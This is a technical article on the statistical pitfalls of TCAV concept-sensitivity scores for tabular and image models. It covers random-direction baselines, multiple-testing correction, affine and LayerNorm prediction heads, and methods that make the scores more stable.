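Pfau and colleagues explain that scores from shuffled labels are not normally distributed and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary. The ordering in the table also fits the argument that unit vectors are a weak baseline. But nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses texture to classify sharks, so some of the "false" positives may be real effects. The researchers point out that the correct answer would be known for an untrained network, but concept classifiers are often less accurate on such networks.

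The t-test can catch directions that change a lot from run to run. In the original experiments, it removed a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class at one layer, and "striped" was always the most important concept in the remaining layers. But the test is poor at catching meaningless directions that stay the same across runs.

### Ranking the concept among random scores

A better test is to compute the score for $B$ random directions and count how many of them, $b$, score at least as high as the concept. The p-value is then

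$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

If 9 of 999 random directions score at least as high as the concept, $p$ is 0.01. Adding more random directions makes this estimate more precise but doesn't move it towards zero. In the four-activation example, $p$ stays near 0.5 whether $B$ is 99 or 9,999.

The two ones in the formula count the concept itself as one of the draws, so $p$ can never be exactly zero. *From Activation to Specificity* uses this formula. Pfau and colleagues use $b/B$, which gives zero whenever no random direction does as well as the concept.

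Counting only higher scores is appropriate if the analyst predicted in advance that the concept would raise the output. Otherwise, $b$ should count every random score at least as far from the null mean as the concept's score is. In the four-activation example, the concept's score of 0.5 is 0.125 from the null mean of 0.375, and every possible random score is at least that far from the mean, so the two-sided p-value is 1.

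If the concept's score is an average over 30 runs, each random score must also be an average over 30 runs. The analyst should pick a random set to use as $P$, compare it with 30 other random sets and average the results, then repeat the whole procedure $B$ times. A meaningless $P$ is then tested over as many runs as the real concept was, so their scores can be compared fairly for consistency.

Testing many random directions takes relatively little computation. The gradients don't depend on the direction, so the analyst computes them once and takes new dot products for each random vector. With differences of means, each new direction requires only two averages. Fitting thousands of support vector machines takes longer, but it is practical because a single token of a tabular transformer is small.

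For an in-context model like TabPFN, whatever the analyst holds fixed for the concept examples also has to stay fixed for the random rows.

### Many concepts and many layers

Testing five concepts at all 24 in-context layers of TabPFN-3 requires 120 tests. At the 5% level, about six would come out significant even if every concept were meaningless. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. With $B$ random directions, the smallest possible p-value of a rank test is $1/(1+B)$, so reaching that threshold takes at least 2,399 random directions.

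The correction must cover every test the analyst ran, including those left out of the final charts. Kim and colleagues divided their threshold by two, although they tested many combinations of concepts and layers. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) is stricter. It tests whether a concept direction found in one set of images also fits other sets, compares the result with differences between randomly paired images, and applies the correction across the comparisons.

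The Bonferroni correction is conservative when tests are correlated, as they are for neighbouring layers with similar activations, so it can miss real effects. Choosing one or two layers before looking at any scores is often better and takes less computation. Pfau and colleagues note that the computation their test requires can grow with the square of the number of layers, because each extra layer adds a test and increases the number of shuffles every test needs.

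### A recent example from online courses

In *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Glandorf, Fawzi and Käser (2026) followed much of the usual practice. They trained a small neural network to predict when students pause or rewind a lecture video. Its inputs were embeddings, lists of numbers that larger pre-trained models had computed from the video, speech and slides. Like a tabular model's prediction head, the network is small and works on fixed-length vectors, although the data are neither tables nor images in the ordinary sense.

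The concepts were 15 features of a lecture, such as a visible formula, a visible instructor or a change of slide. GPT-5 labelled them at 6,000 moments. For each concept, the researchers fitted a direction and a random counterpart with the same regularization. Their score is the share of positive predictions for which the sensitivity to the concept is greater than the sensitivity to the random direction:

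$$\nabla h \cdot v_C > \nabla h \cdot v_R \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \nabla h \cdot (v_C - v_R) > 0$$

The rearranged form is the ordinary TCAV score for the direction $v_C - v_R$. The random vector is now part of the direction being scored, so the analyst still needs a null distribution to judge the result.

Glandorf and colleagues repeated the procedure 25 times with different training and test splits, and used Welch's test to compare the scores with 0.5. They applied a Bonferroni correction for 15 concepts and 10 sets of activations, which lowers a threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0003. All 15 concepts were significant in at least one set of activations. Changes of slide scored close to 1 in every input embedding, and many other scores were near 0 or 1.

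The study corrects for multiple testing, which is a strength. Its t-test is weaker evidence, because the 25 splits reuse the same labelled moments and so are not independent. A direction that changes little between splits can pass easily, whatever it represents. It is also a little worrying that all 15 concepts passed, given how often the t-test found effects for sharks and aprons.

A more favourable explanation is that the researchers chose these features because theory connects them with how people learn from videos, and most did correlate with pausing and rewinding. But they also report that the scores for the combined embedding closely resembled those correlations. As with the income scores for Adult, a model could produce this pattern without using the individual concepts. Testing a few deliberately irrelevant features on the same 25 splits would have shown how often such features give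 significant results.

### What an unusual score means

If a concept beats a suitable baseline, the output responds more strongly or more consistently to the concept's direction than to most meaningless directions. This rules out some explanations based on chance, but it doesn't show that the model uses the concept.

The calculation for Adult is a counterexample. The head used nothing specific to the concept, but a gap of 0.5 in income rates produced a sensitivity of 0.86. If the gradient points along the income direction, 0.86 is also the cosine between the gradient and the concept direction. A cosine of that size is about 12 standard deviations from zero for random unit vectors in 192 dimensions. Even if the activations vary in only 10 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 1,000 would have a cosine that far from zero. The concept would therefore pass a rank test against either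 baseline even though the model does not use it.

Nicolson and colleagues describe a related problem, entanglement, in which the direction for one concept also represents another. In one of their artificial datasets, every red shape is a triangle and every triangle is red. The examples of "red" and "triangle" would be the same pictures, so they would give the same direction. Both concepts would then beat the baseline by the same margin, regardless of which one the network used.

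For tables, the analyst can account for part of this problem in the baseline by drawing random sets with the same shares of high earners as the "doctorate" set and its comparison set. If the correlation with income is the only reason for the doctorate's score, its unscaled mean sensitivity should be typical of these random sets. A value well outside their range would need another explanation, which might be the doctorate itself, age, occupation or anything else that distinguishes people with doctorates from others with the same income.

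## What changes when the score is taken at the prediction head?

Many neural networks end with a single linear layer. If an analyst reads the activation just before that layer, the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1 for any concept and any set of inputs. Most tabular transformers have more elaborate heads, so whether this happens depends on the model and on where in the head the analyst reads the activation.

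### Why an affine head gives only 0 or 1

A function is affine if it takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. For class $k$, an affine head computes

$$h_k(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

where $w_k$ contains one weight for each entry of the activation $a$. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove what this implies for concept scores. A step of size $\epsilon$ along the concept direction $v$ changes the logit by

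$$h_k(a + \epsilon v) - h_k(a) = \epsilon\, w_k \cdot v$$

The sensitivity is $w_k \cdot v$ for every input because it doesn't depend on the activation $a$. The TCAV score is the fraction of inputs with positive sensitivity, so it is 1 if $w_k \cdot v$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

With a difference-of-means direction, we can go a step further. The average of an affine function over a group is the function's value at the group's average activation, so

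$$w_k \cdot (\mu_P - \mu_N) = (\text{average logit in } P) - (\text{average logit in } N)$$

A TCAV score of 1 then means only that the rows with the concept have a higher average logit than the comparison rows, which an analyst could learn from the model's outputs alone. "Doctorate" would score 1 in any income model that gives people with doctorates a higher average high-income logit, even one that uses only occupation and hours. This is an exact form of the base-rate problem from the Adult study. The equation does not hold for classifier directions, which also depend on how the activation's entries vary together.

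### What happens to the baselines

A random unit vector $v$ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so $w_k \cdot v$ is positive for half of all random directions. Those directions score 1, and the rest score 0. If a concept scores 1, about half the random directions tie with it, so a one-sided rank test gives a p-value of about 0.5. No concept can pass that test on its TCAV score, however strongly the output responds to it.

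The t-test fails in the opposite way. Suppose an analyst fits a concept 30 times against different random sets, and $w_k \cdot v$ is always between 0.001 and 0.003. All 30 scores are 1, with a standard deviation of zero, so the difference from 0.5 looks infinitely significant. A concept whose $w_k \cdot v$ is always around 3 gets the same result.

It is better to report $w_k \cdot v$ itself, with $v$ scaled to length 1, or its cosine

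$$\cos(w_k, v) = \frac{w_k \cdot v}{\lVert w_k \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

and to rank that number among the values for random directions. In a layer with 192 entries, about 39% of random unit vectors have a cosine of at least 0.02 with $w_k$, but fewer than 1 in 10,000 have a cosine of at least 0.3. The TCAV score is 1 in both cases. Differences between random sets of rows are again a stricter baseline than unit vectors.

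A nearly affine head has almost the same problem, because its gradient hardly changes from row to row. That could be why so many scores in the lecture-video study by Glandorf and colleagues were close to 0 or 1.

### How well the last layer stands in for earlier ones

Aslam and colleagues treat the theorem mainly as a way to save time. At an affine head, a single dot product replaces the gradients that would otherwise be computed for every input. If earlier layers gave similar scores, an analyst could use the penultimate layer, just before the final linear layer, as a proxy for them.

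They tested this on three image networks (Inception v3, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and one language model, RoBERTa. The five datasets covered faces, skin lesions, artificial shapes, everyday photographs and toxic comments on Wikipedia. None of them was tabular. With 28 concepts and 50 pairs of concept and class, the researchers measured the agreement between layer $l$ and the penultimate layer $l_p$ as

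$$\bar{A}(l, l_p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \big(1 - |\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,l} - \mathrm{TCAV}_{c,l_p}|\big)$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of concepts. They compared support vector machine directions with SignalCAV, their name for the pattern CAV (the difference of means). The paper describes the agreement as mostly above 0.75 up to four layers before the penultimate one. Counting the values in its tables, which cover five earlier layers per network, gives the following:

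| Network | Above 0.75 with SignalCAV | Above 0.75 with support vector machine | Lowest SignalCAV value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.237 |
| ResNet-50 | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.244 |
| DenseNet-121 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0.200 |
| RoBERTa | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.000 |

An agreement of 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds, because the expected agreement is already 0.5 when the penultimate score is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the earlier layer's score.

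Some of the highest values also follow from the mathematics. In ResNet-50 and Inception v3, only average pooling separates the last block from the final linear layer. Because averaging is linear, the sensitivity to an unscaled difference of means is the same before and after pooling, so the two scores must agree if the example sets are the same. In the tables, the values for these layers are 1.000 on three of the four image datasets and about 0.96 on the other.

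Support vector machine directions don't have this guarantee. For the concept "necktie" in Inception v3, they scored 1.000 after pooling but 0.533 before it, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen scores of 1 and 14 scores of 0 would produce that mean and standard deviation, so the sign before pooling was close to random.

SignalCAV didn't always do better. On ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs, support vector machine directions agreed better in most layers of Inception v3 and ResNet-50. Aslam and colleagues suggest that the difference of means gives a worse direction when a task is complex, and recommend the support vector machine for such tasks.

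SignalCAV scores varied less between runs than those from a support vector machine in 11 of 13 combinations of network and dataset. In RoBERTa, for example, the average standard deviation was 0.000, compared with 0.162 for the support vector machine. Aslam and colleagues explain that a support vector machine depends on the examples closest to its boundary, which change with each random set, whereas a mean uses all the examples. This is a good reason to prefer the difference of means when repeatability matters. But at an affine layer, a standard deviation of zero shows only that $w_k \cdot v$ kept its sign in every run.

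The researchers also checked whether SignalCAV finds the right direction. In their photographs of faces, 99.35% of blond people wear no necktie, so they expected "necktie" to count in favour of "not blond". SignalCAV scored 1.000 at all 15 layers tested. At the penultimate layer, this score shows only that pictures with neckties have a higher average "not blond" logit than pictures without. A network that used only hair would get the same score, as long as people with neckties were blond less often than people without.

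The proxy has not been tested on tabular models. Late layers of tabular foundation models are often redundant, which makes some agreement plausible. However, the time savings of 12.5% to 31.9% that Aslam and colleagues measured on image networks would hardly justify giving up the scores at the other layers.

### FT-Transformer's head and its two dead directions

Gorishniy and colleagues describe three networks for tabular data whose prediction heads differ. Their multilayer perceptron ends with a linear layer after the last hidden layer, so the theorem applies to it exactly. FT-Transformer applies LayerNorm, then a ReLU, then a linear layer to the final CLS token.

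LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the activation's $d$ entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu \mathbf{1}}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i - \mu)^2$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. To find how the result responds to a small change in $x_j$, note that $\mu$ rises at the rate $1/d$ and $\sigma$ at the rate $\hat{x}_j/d$. The quotient rule then gives

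$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\delta_{ij} - 1/d}{\sigma} - \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\hat{x}_j}{d}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Collecting these rates into a matrix, called the Jacobian, gives

$$J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{d} - \frac{\hat{x}\hat{x}^\top}{d}\right)$$

The entries of $\hat{x}$ sum to zero and their squares sum to $d$. Therefore

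$$J\mathbf{1} = \frac{1}{\sigma}(\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{1} - 0) = 0, \qquad J\hat{x} = \frac{1}{\sigma}(\hat{x} - 0 - \hat{x}) = 0$$

A step along $\mathbf{1}$ adds the same amount to every entry, and LayerNorm subtracts it again. A step along $\hat{x}$ stretches the entries away from their mean, and the division by $\sigma$ undoes the stretch. Large steps make no difference either, unlike a ReLU's zero gradient, which a larger step can escape. (In practice, software adds a tiny constant to $\sigma^2$, so the second cancellation is very slightly incomplete.)

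A random direction loses only two dimensions out of $d$, which hardly matters, but a concept direction could lose much more. For example, if "financially stretched" rows differ from other rows mainly in the size of their CLS activations, a probe could detect the concept easily, but the head could not respond to it.

LayerNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned weight $\gamma_i$ and adds a learned constant. For a given row, let $u$ be the vector with entries $w_i\gamma_i$ where the ReLU lets the entry through and 0 elsewhere. The sensitivity at the final CLS token is

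$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(u \cdot v - \frac{(u \cdot \mathbf{1})(v \cdot \mathbf{1})}{d} - \frac{(u \cdot \hat{x})(v \cdot \hat{x})}{d}\right)$$

$\sigma$, $\hat{x}$ and $u$ all depend on the row, so the TCAV score can fall between 0 and 1. Even the sign can change, for example with four entries, output weights $w = (2, 1, 4, 1)$, every $\gamma_i$ equal to 1, no added constants, and $v = (1, 0, 0, 0)$.

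| CLS activation | After LayerNorm | $u$ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2 − 0.75 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| (2, 0, 2, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, 0, 4, 0) | 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −1 |

Without LayerNorm, both sensitivities would be 2, since the step raises an entry with a weight of 2. With LayerNorm, raising one entry lowers some of the others, and in the second row the lowered entry has a weight of 4. Skipping LayerNorm when computing the gradient would give a score of 1 instead of 0.5.

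The factor $1/\sigma$ affects the mean sensitivity but not the TCAV score. FT-Transformer normalises activations before each layer, so the size of the CLS token still varies between rows when it reaches the head. Rows with a small $\sigma$ therefore carry extra weight in the mean.

If the analyst instead reads the activation after the ReLU, only the linear layer remains and every score is 0 or 1 again. Aslam and colleagues chose such a point in RoBERTa, whose standard head is not affine, so that their theorem would apply. The CLS token before LayerNorm is the better choice for an analyst who wants to know whether a concept's effect differs between rows.

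The third network, a tabular version of ResNet, uses BatchNorm instead of LayerNorm. BatchNorm rescales each entry with averages that stay fixed after training, so it is affine at prediction time and cancels neither direction.

### The heads of TabICL and TabPFN

None of the current foundation-model heads in the table below is affine at its input.

| Model | Head | Output |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, classification | Two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units | Logits for up to 10 classes |
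| TabICLv2, regression | Two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units | 999 quantiles |
| TabPFN-2.6 and earlier, classification | Small network with a fixed number of outputs | Class logits |
| TabPFN-3, classification | Attention over the labelled rows | Log-probabilities for up to 160 classes |
| TabPFN-3, regression | Two-layer network | 5,000 buckets |

Qu and colleagues use hierarchical classification for tasks with more than 10 classes, which gives the analyst several smaller decisions to score. In all the two-layer heads, the activation after the hidden layer's nonlinearity is an affine point, as is the activation after FT-Transformer's ReLU.

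TabPFN-3's classifier has no weights for particular classes, because it averages the labels of matching context rows. To measure the match, Prior Labs turn the new row's vector into a query $q$ and each labelled row's vector into a key $k_n$. With a single attention head of width $D$, the log-odds of class 1 against class 0 are

$$\log\frac{p_1}{p_0} = \log\sum_{n:\,y_n=1} e^{q \cdot k_n/\sqrt{D}} - \log\sum_{n:\,y_n=0} e^{q \cdot k_n/\sqrt{D}}$$

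The gradient of the log-odds with respect to the query is $(\bar{k}_1 - \bar{k}_0)/\sqrt{D}$, where $\bar{k}_c$ is the attention-weighted average key of the labelled rows in class $c$. A step therefore raises the log-odds if it moves the query away from the low earners' keys and towards the high earners' keys. These averages replace the fixed vector $w$. They differ between new rows, because each row attends to different labelled rows, and they change if the user supplies another context.

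The real decoder also rescales the queries and, according to Gong and colleagues, averages the probabilities from six attention heads of width 64. These steps make the formula longer, but the gradient still comes from the labelled rows. Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026) lists a readout of the decoder's attention among its August additions. This readout could help an analyst find the labelled rows behind an unusual sensitivity.

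TabPFN-3 converts the probabilities into logits with $\log(\mathrm{clip}(p))$, where clipping keeps the logarithm's input above zero. When a class's probability falls below the clipping limit, its logit is constant, so its gradient is zero in every direction. Rows where this happens lower the TCAV score even though they provide no evidence about the concept.

The same decoder fits the activations at every in-context layer, so it can be attached to an early layer to score concepts there. Gong and colleagues distinguish information that is present at a layer from information in a form that the decoder can use. A score taken by attaching the decoder early measures how the decoder would respond if the later layers did not exist. An ordinary TCAV score can differ because its gradient passes through those layers.

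Attention doesn't always make a prediction head nonlinear. In the main decoder of *FlexTab* (2026), another model for tables, each target attends to just one row token, so the attention weight is always 1 and the step reduces to adding a linear projection to the query. The feed-forward and normalisation layers around it make that head nonlinear.

### Which output to differentiate

Suppose a step along $v$ raises the class-1 logit by 0.2 and the class-0 logit by 0.5. This counts as positive in the ordinary TCAV score for class 1. But the class-1 logit has fallen by 0.3 relative to the class-0 logit, so a row that started with a class-1 probability of 50% is now at 42.6%.

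A model's predictions don't determine its individual logits. Adding the same vector $r$ to the weights of both classes in an affine head changes both logits by $r \cdot a$ but leaves every probability the same. If $r \cdot v = -0.4$, the class-1 sensitivity changes from 0.2 to −0.2 and the other class's from 0.5 to 0.1. The class-1 score therefore drops from 1 to 0, even though the predictions are the same for every input. The difference between the sensitivities stays at −0.3, which is another reason to score the logit difference.

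Differentiating the probability also solves this problem, but it changes the sizes. If $S_j$ is the sensitivity of logit $j$, then

$$\nabla p_k \cdot v = p_k\Big(S_k - \sum_j p_j S_j\Big)$$

With two classes, the sensitivity of the class 1 probability is $p_1(1 - p_1)(S_1 - S_0)$, so it always has the same sign as the sensitivity of the logit difference, $S_1 - S_0$. The factor $p_1(1 - p_1)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%, so the mean probability sensitivity mostly reflects rows where the model is uncertain. That may suit a lender interested in applicants near a cutoff, but it will make the concept seem unimportant for everyone else.

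With three or more classes, the sign of a probability's sensitivity can vary between rows even when the head is affine. Suppose the logits for classes 1, 2 and 3 have sensitivities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. For a row with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the probability-weighted average of these sensitivities is 0.34, which is above class 2's 0.2, so the probability of class 2 falls. For a row with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 0.11, so the probability of class 2 rises. The TCAV score for the class 2 probability can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1, although the score for its logit is exactly 1. If the question is why the model chose one class over another, the difference between their logits is easier to interpret.

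Two kinds of model need no correction for binary tasks. The first has a single output that a sigmoid converts to a probability, so that output is already the log-odds. The second, which includes TabPFN-3, has logits that are log-probabilities, so above the clipping limit a logit can rise only if its probability does.

In regression, the individual outputs are rarely of interest. TabICLv2's point prediction is the average of its 999 quantiles, so the sensitivity of the prediction is the average of their sensitivities. A concept could raise the upper quantiles and lower the lower ones by the same amount, making the prediction less certain without changing the average. To detect this, the analyst can score the gap between two quantiles, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles.

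TabPFN's regressors divide the target's range into buckets and give each a probability. If bucket $b$ has the value $c_b$, and the prediction $\hat{y}$ is the average of these values weighted by probability, then

$$\nabla \hat{y} \cdot v = \sum_b p_b\,(c_b - \hat{y})\,S_b$$

The prediction rises if the step shifts probability from buckets below $\hat{y}$ to buckets above it. Scoring a single bucket's logit would capture very little of this shift.

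### Several heads on one body

A model can use one activation for several predictions. Take the direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ from the four-activation example and give the model three linear heads:

| Output | Weights | $w \cdot v$ | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Owns a home | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0 |
| Has a pension | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 0 |

The activations and the concept direction are the same for all three heads, so a probe would detect the concept equally well in each case. The scores differ because the heads use the activation differently. The concept lowers the home-ownership output and has no effect on the pension output, but both scores are 0. Each score applies to a specific pair of concept and output, so a statement like "the model is sensitive to the concept" is incomplete without the output.

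Mincu and colleagues published an example, a network for artificial time series in which one of the two outputs barely responded to the concept that controlled the other.

*FlexTab* has separate heads for regression, general classification, binary classification and clustering. A concept could score high at a classification head and low at the clustering head without contradiction. An auditor would need to score the concept at each head that affects a decision.

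Comparisons between tasks are harder in other foundation models. TabICLv2 has separate weights for classification and regression, so a difference between the two scores may come from anywhere in the network. Prior Labs describe TabPFN-3.5 as having one multitask checkpoint, which could remove the difference in weights. Even with identical weights, predicting income and predicting home ownership require different labels on the context rows, so the concept direction must be fitted again for each task.

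## How stable are the scores?

A TCAV score can change when the analyst draws different example rows, reads a different layer or retrains the model. Collecting more examples reduces only the variation caused by the choice of rows, so a score that barely changes between repeated runs on one model may still change a lot at another layer or after retraining.

### How the direction settles down

Suppose an analyst keeps the same 50 rows of people with doctorates and draws $N$ random rows to compare them with. (In this section $N$ is a number of rows, not a set.) A different draw would give a slightly different concept direction. Wenkmann and Garreau measure this variability by adding up the variances of the direction's entries. For an unscaled difference of means, the result is exact:

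$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_0)}{N}$$

Here $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of the random rows' activations, and tr is the trace, the sum of the variances on its diagonal. Using ten times as many random rows cuts the variance to a tenth. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, as $N$ grows, logistic regression and support vector machines approach the same rate under certain conditions. One condition for logistic regression is that the random activations surround the concept's average activation.

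The sensitivity of one row is the dot product of the direction with a gradient that doesn't depend on the draw, so the sensitivity's variance also falls as $1/N$. The researchers tested this with 10 to 300 random examples on images, text, combined image and text models, and the Adult dataset, and report that directions became steadier at roughly the predicted rate in all four settings. The Adult model was a small network, not a transformer, and the concepts were "male" and "female".

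The formula treats the concept rows as fixed. If they are also a sample, their own variability matters, and Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance of a difference of means as

$$\mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_0}{N} + \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C}$$

for $n_C$ concept rows with covariance $\Sigma_C$. Suppose the two covariances are equal. With 50 doctorate holders and 50 random rows, the result is 0.04 times that covariance. With 5,000 random rows it is 0.0202 times, and no number of random rows can bring it below 0.02. For a rare concept, finding more people who have it is therefore worth much more than drawing more people at random.

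On Adult, Wenkmann and Garreau also varied how they fitted the logistic regression. Changing the random seed made little difference, but a stronger penalty on the weights made the direction steadier. Part of that gain may be trivial, because the penalty shrinks the weight vector, which reduces its variance. But the TCAV score, which ignores the direction's length, also became steadier, so at least part of the benefit is real.

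### Why the score can stay noisy

In most of these experiments, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling even as more random examples made the direction steadier. Wenkmann and Garreau explain this informally. If a row's sensitivity is near zero, a tiny change in the direction can flip its sign, and the score counts each flip in full. If a class contains many such rows, the score keeps fluctuating.

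We can work out when this noise would be permanent. Let $S_\infty$ be the sensitivity that a row would have with unlimited random examples, and let $V/N$ be the variance of the estimate from $N$ examples. For large $N$, the probability that the row counts as positive is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,S_\infty}{\sqrt{V}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. If $S_\infty$ is exactly zero, this is 0.5 however large $N$ gets. Otherwise it eventually reaches 0 or 1. A permanent plateau therefore requires rows whose gradients are not zero but are exactly perpendicular to the limiting direction. Rows with a zero gradient don't contribute, because they never count as positive. If the sensitivities are spread smoothly around zero, the band of unstable rows gets narrower as $N$ grows, and the score should slowly settle down.

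The Adult results suggest that the scores also vary because the concept directions themselves do. Wenkmann and Garreau fitted variance curves of the form $a/N + b$, where $N$ is the number of random examples and $b$ is the variance that would remain if that number were unlimited. For support vector machine directions, the TCAV score's remaining variance was between 0.05 and 0.10, a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.31. At the first hidden layer, the directions themselves had a remaining variance of 0.30 for "female" and 0.47 for "male", while the part that shrinks with $N$ was below 0.02 at 300 examples. These directions would still vary with more random examples, so borderline rows may explain only some of the noise in the scores.

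When the direction was fitted as a difference of means at the same layer, the score's remaining variance was only 0.0003. At 300 random examples, the fitted curves give a standard deviation of about 0.08 for the difference of means and 0.24 to 0.32 for the support vector machine. For a tabular model, changing how the direction is fitted may stabilize the scores more than adding rows.

### Averaging several runs

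The established way to make the scores more stable is to split the examples into $s$ batches, fit a direction to each and average the $s$ scores. Schnoor and colleagues call this Multi-TCAV. If the scores are independent and have the same variance, their average has $1/s$ of that variance. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs of modest size for a stable TCAV score, and a single large run for a stable direction.

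A drawback of splitting is that each direction now comes from fewer examples. Schnoor and colleagues analyse this trade-off for one fixed row. They assume that its estimated sensitivity $S$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$, where $\mu$ is the true sensitivity and $N$ is now the total number of examples. The signal-to-noise ratio is then $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma$.

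For a weak positive signal with a ratio of 0.4, a single direction fitted to all the examples gives the row a positive sensitivity with probability $\Phi(0.4)$, or 0.66. The row's sign count is therefore 1 in 66% of analyses and 0 in the rest, with a variance of $0.66 \times 0.34$, or about 0.23. With five batches, the ratio in each falls to $0.4/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.18. The average score then has a mean of $\Phi(0.18)$, or 0.57, and a variance of $0.57 \times 0.43 / 5$, or about 0.05. The average score varies much less between analyses, but it is also closer to the neutral value of 0.5, even though the true sensitivity is positive.

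### Replacing the count with a smooth function

α-TCAV replaces the sign count with $\Phi(\alpha S)$. A sensitivity of zero contributes 0.5, a large positive one nearly 1 and a large negative one nearly 0. The number $\alpha$ sets how sharp the transition is. A very large $\alpha$ restores the ordinary count, and a very small one gives 0.5 for every row.

Taking $\Phi(\alpha S)$ is the same as adding normal noise with variance $1/\alpha^2$ to $S$ and calculating the probability that the sum is positive. This makes it easier to understand the two values of $\alpha$ that Schnoor and colleagues recommend:

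$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{N}{s-1}}, \qquad \alpha^\dagger = \frac{\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}$$

With $\alpha^*$, the added variance is $(s-1)\sigma^2/N$. Adding this to the existing $\sigma^2/N$ gives $s\sigma^2/N$, the variance in one of the $s$ smaller batches. The score therefore has the same mean as Multi-TCAV but requires only one direction. It is meant to reproduce the usual averaged score with less noise.

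With $\alpha^\dagger$, the score is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate. This interpretation assumes that all values of $\mu$ were equally plausible beforehand. The score suits an analyst who wants to know how certain the sign is.

The table gives the results at a ratio of 0.4 with $s = 5$. Since the true sensitivity is positive, the last column measures the expected squared distance from 1.

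| Method | Mean | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign count, one direction | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Average of five smaller runs | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Smooth score with $\alpha^*$ | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Smooth score with $\alpha^\dagger$ | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Always answering 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.25. For a signal this weak, the ordinary count does worse than that, and the other methods do only slightly better. Splitting the examples into five smaller runs and averaging the results helps when the signal is weak but increases the error when it is strong. At a ratio of 2, the error is 0.06 with splitting, compared with about 0.02 for the ordinary count.

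For a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues divide each row's sensitivity by its own standard deviation, because the same uncertainty in the direction affects rows with different gradients differently:

$$\tau_i^2 = g_i^\top \,\mathrm{Cov}(v)\, g_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for row $i$, $m$ is the number of rows, and $\kappa$ is 1 for the probability version or $1/\sqrt{s-1}$ to match Multi-TCAV. Rows with a zero gradient get a score of 0.5. Doubling a row's gradient doubles both $S_i$ and $\tau_i$, so the score does not measure the size of an effect. With enough examples, even a tiny positive sensitivity scores close to 1. Analysts still need the mean sensitivity to measure size.

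### A test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on an image dataset of bird species, using a fixed image network with a newly trained nonlinear head. They computed scores for ten attributes and ten species with three random seeds, drawing the examples 250 times at each of the sample sizes 40, 160 and 400. The $\alpha^*$ score closely matched the mean of five-batch Multi-TCAV and had the lowest variance of the four methods. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the main benefit was steadier scores.

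For every method, including the ordinary count, the class scores varied less with more examples, though the variability generally fell more slowly than $1/N$. This fits the calculation above, in which the unstable band of rows narrows gradually, better than a permanent plateau.

The test also revealed an error that more examples cannot remove. The researchers compared the scores with two reference directions, one based on pooling all birds with and without an attribute, and the other on comparing them within each species and then averaging. The two directions sometimes gave considerably different counts of rows with positive sensitivity, because an attribute can be common in some species and rare in others. With more examples, the estimates settled on the pooled direction, so the error of some smoothed scores rose slightly when measured against the within-species direction. Similarly, a larger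 sample of doctorate holders could give a more precise estimate of a direction that mixes the doctorate with income.

They advise fitting one direction to all the examples, which contradicts the recommendation to use several modest runs. If their model holds, $\alpha^*$ is never worse than Multi-TCAV in variance or squared error, so the advice is sound. For mean sensitivity, both procedures give the same number when the batches are equal in size and the directions are unscaled differences of means, because the average of the batch directions is then exactly the direction from all the examples.

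### Which assumptions small tables may break

The guarantee for $\alpha^*$ assumes that the estimated directions are normally distributed and that their covariance is known. An average of hundreds of activations is usually close to normally distributed, but an average of 20 may not be, especially if one row has an extreme value or the concept covers two very different groups.

Not knowing the covariance is probably a smaller problem, because $\tau_i$ requires only the variance of the activations along one gradient, not the full covariance of their 192 entries. If the 20 concept rows dominate the uncertainty and their activations are roughly normal, the estimate of $\tau_i$ will typically be off by about 16%. That error is tolerable, although the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

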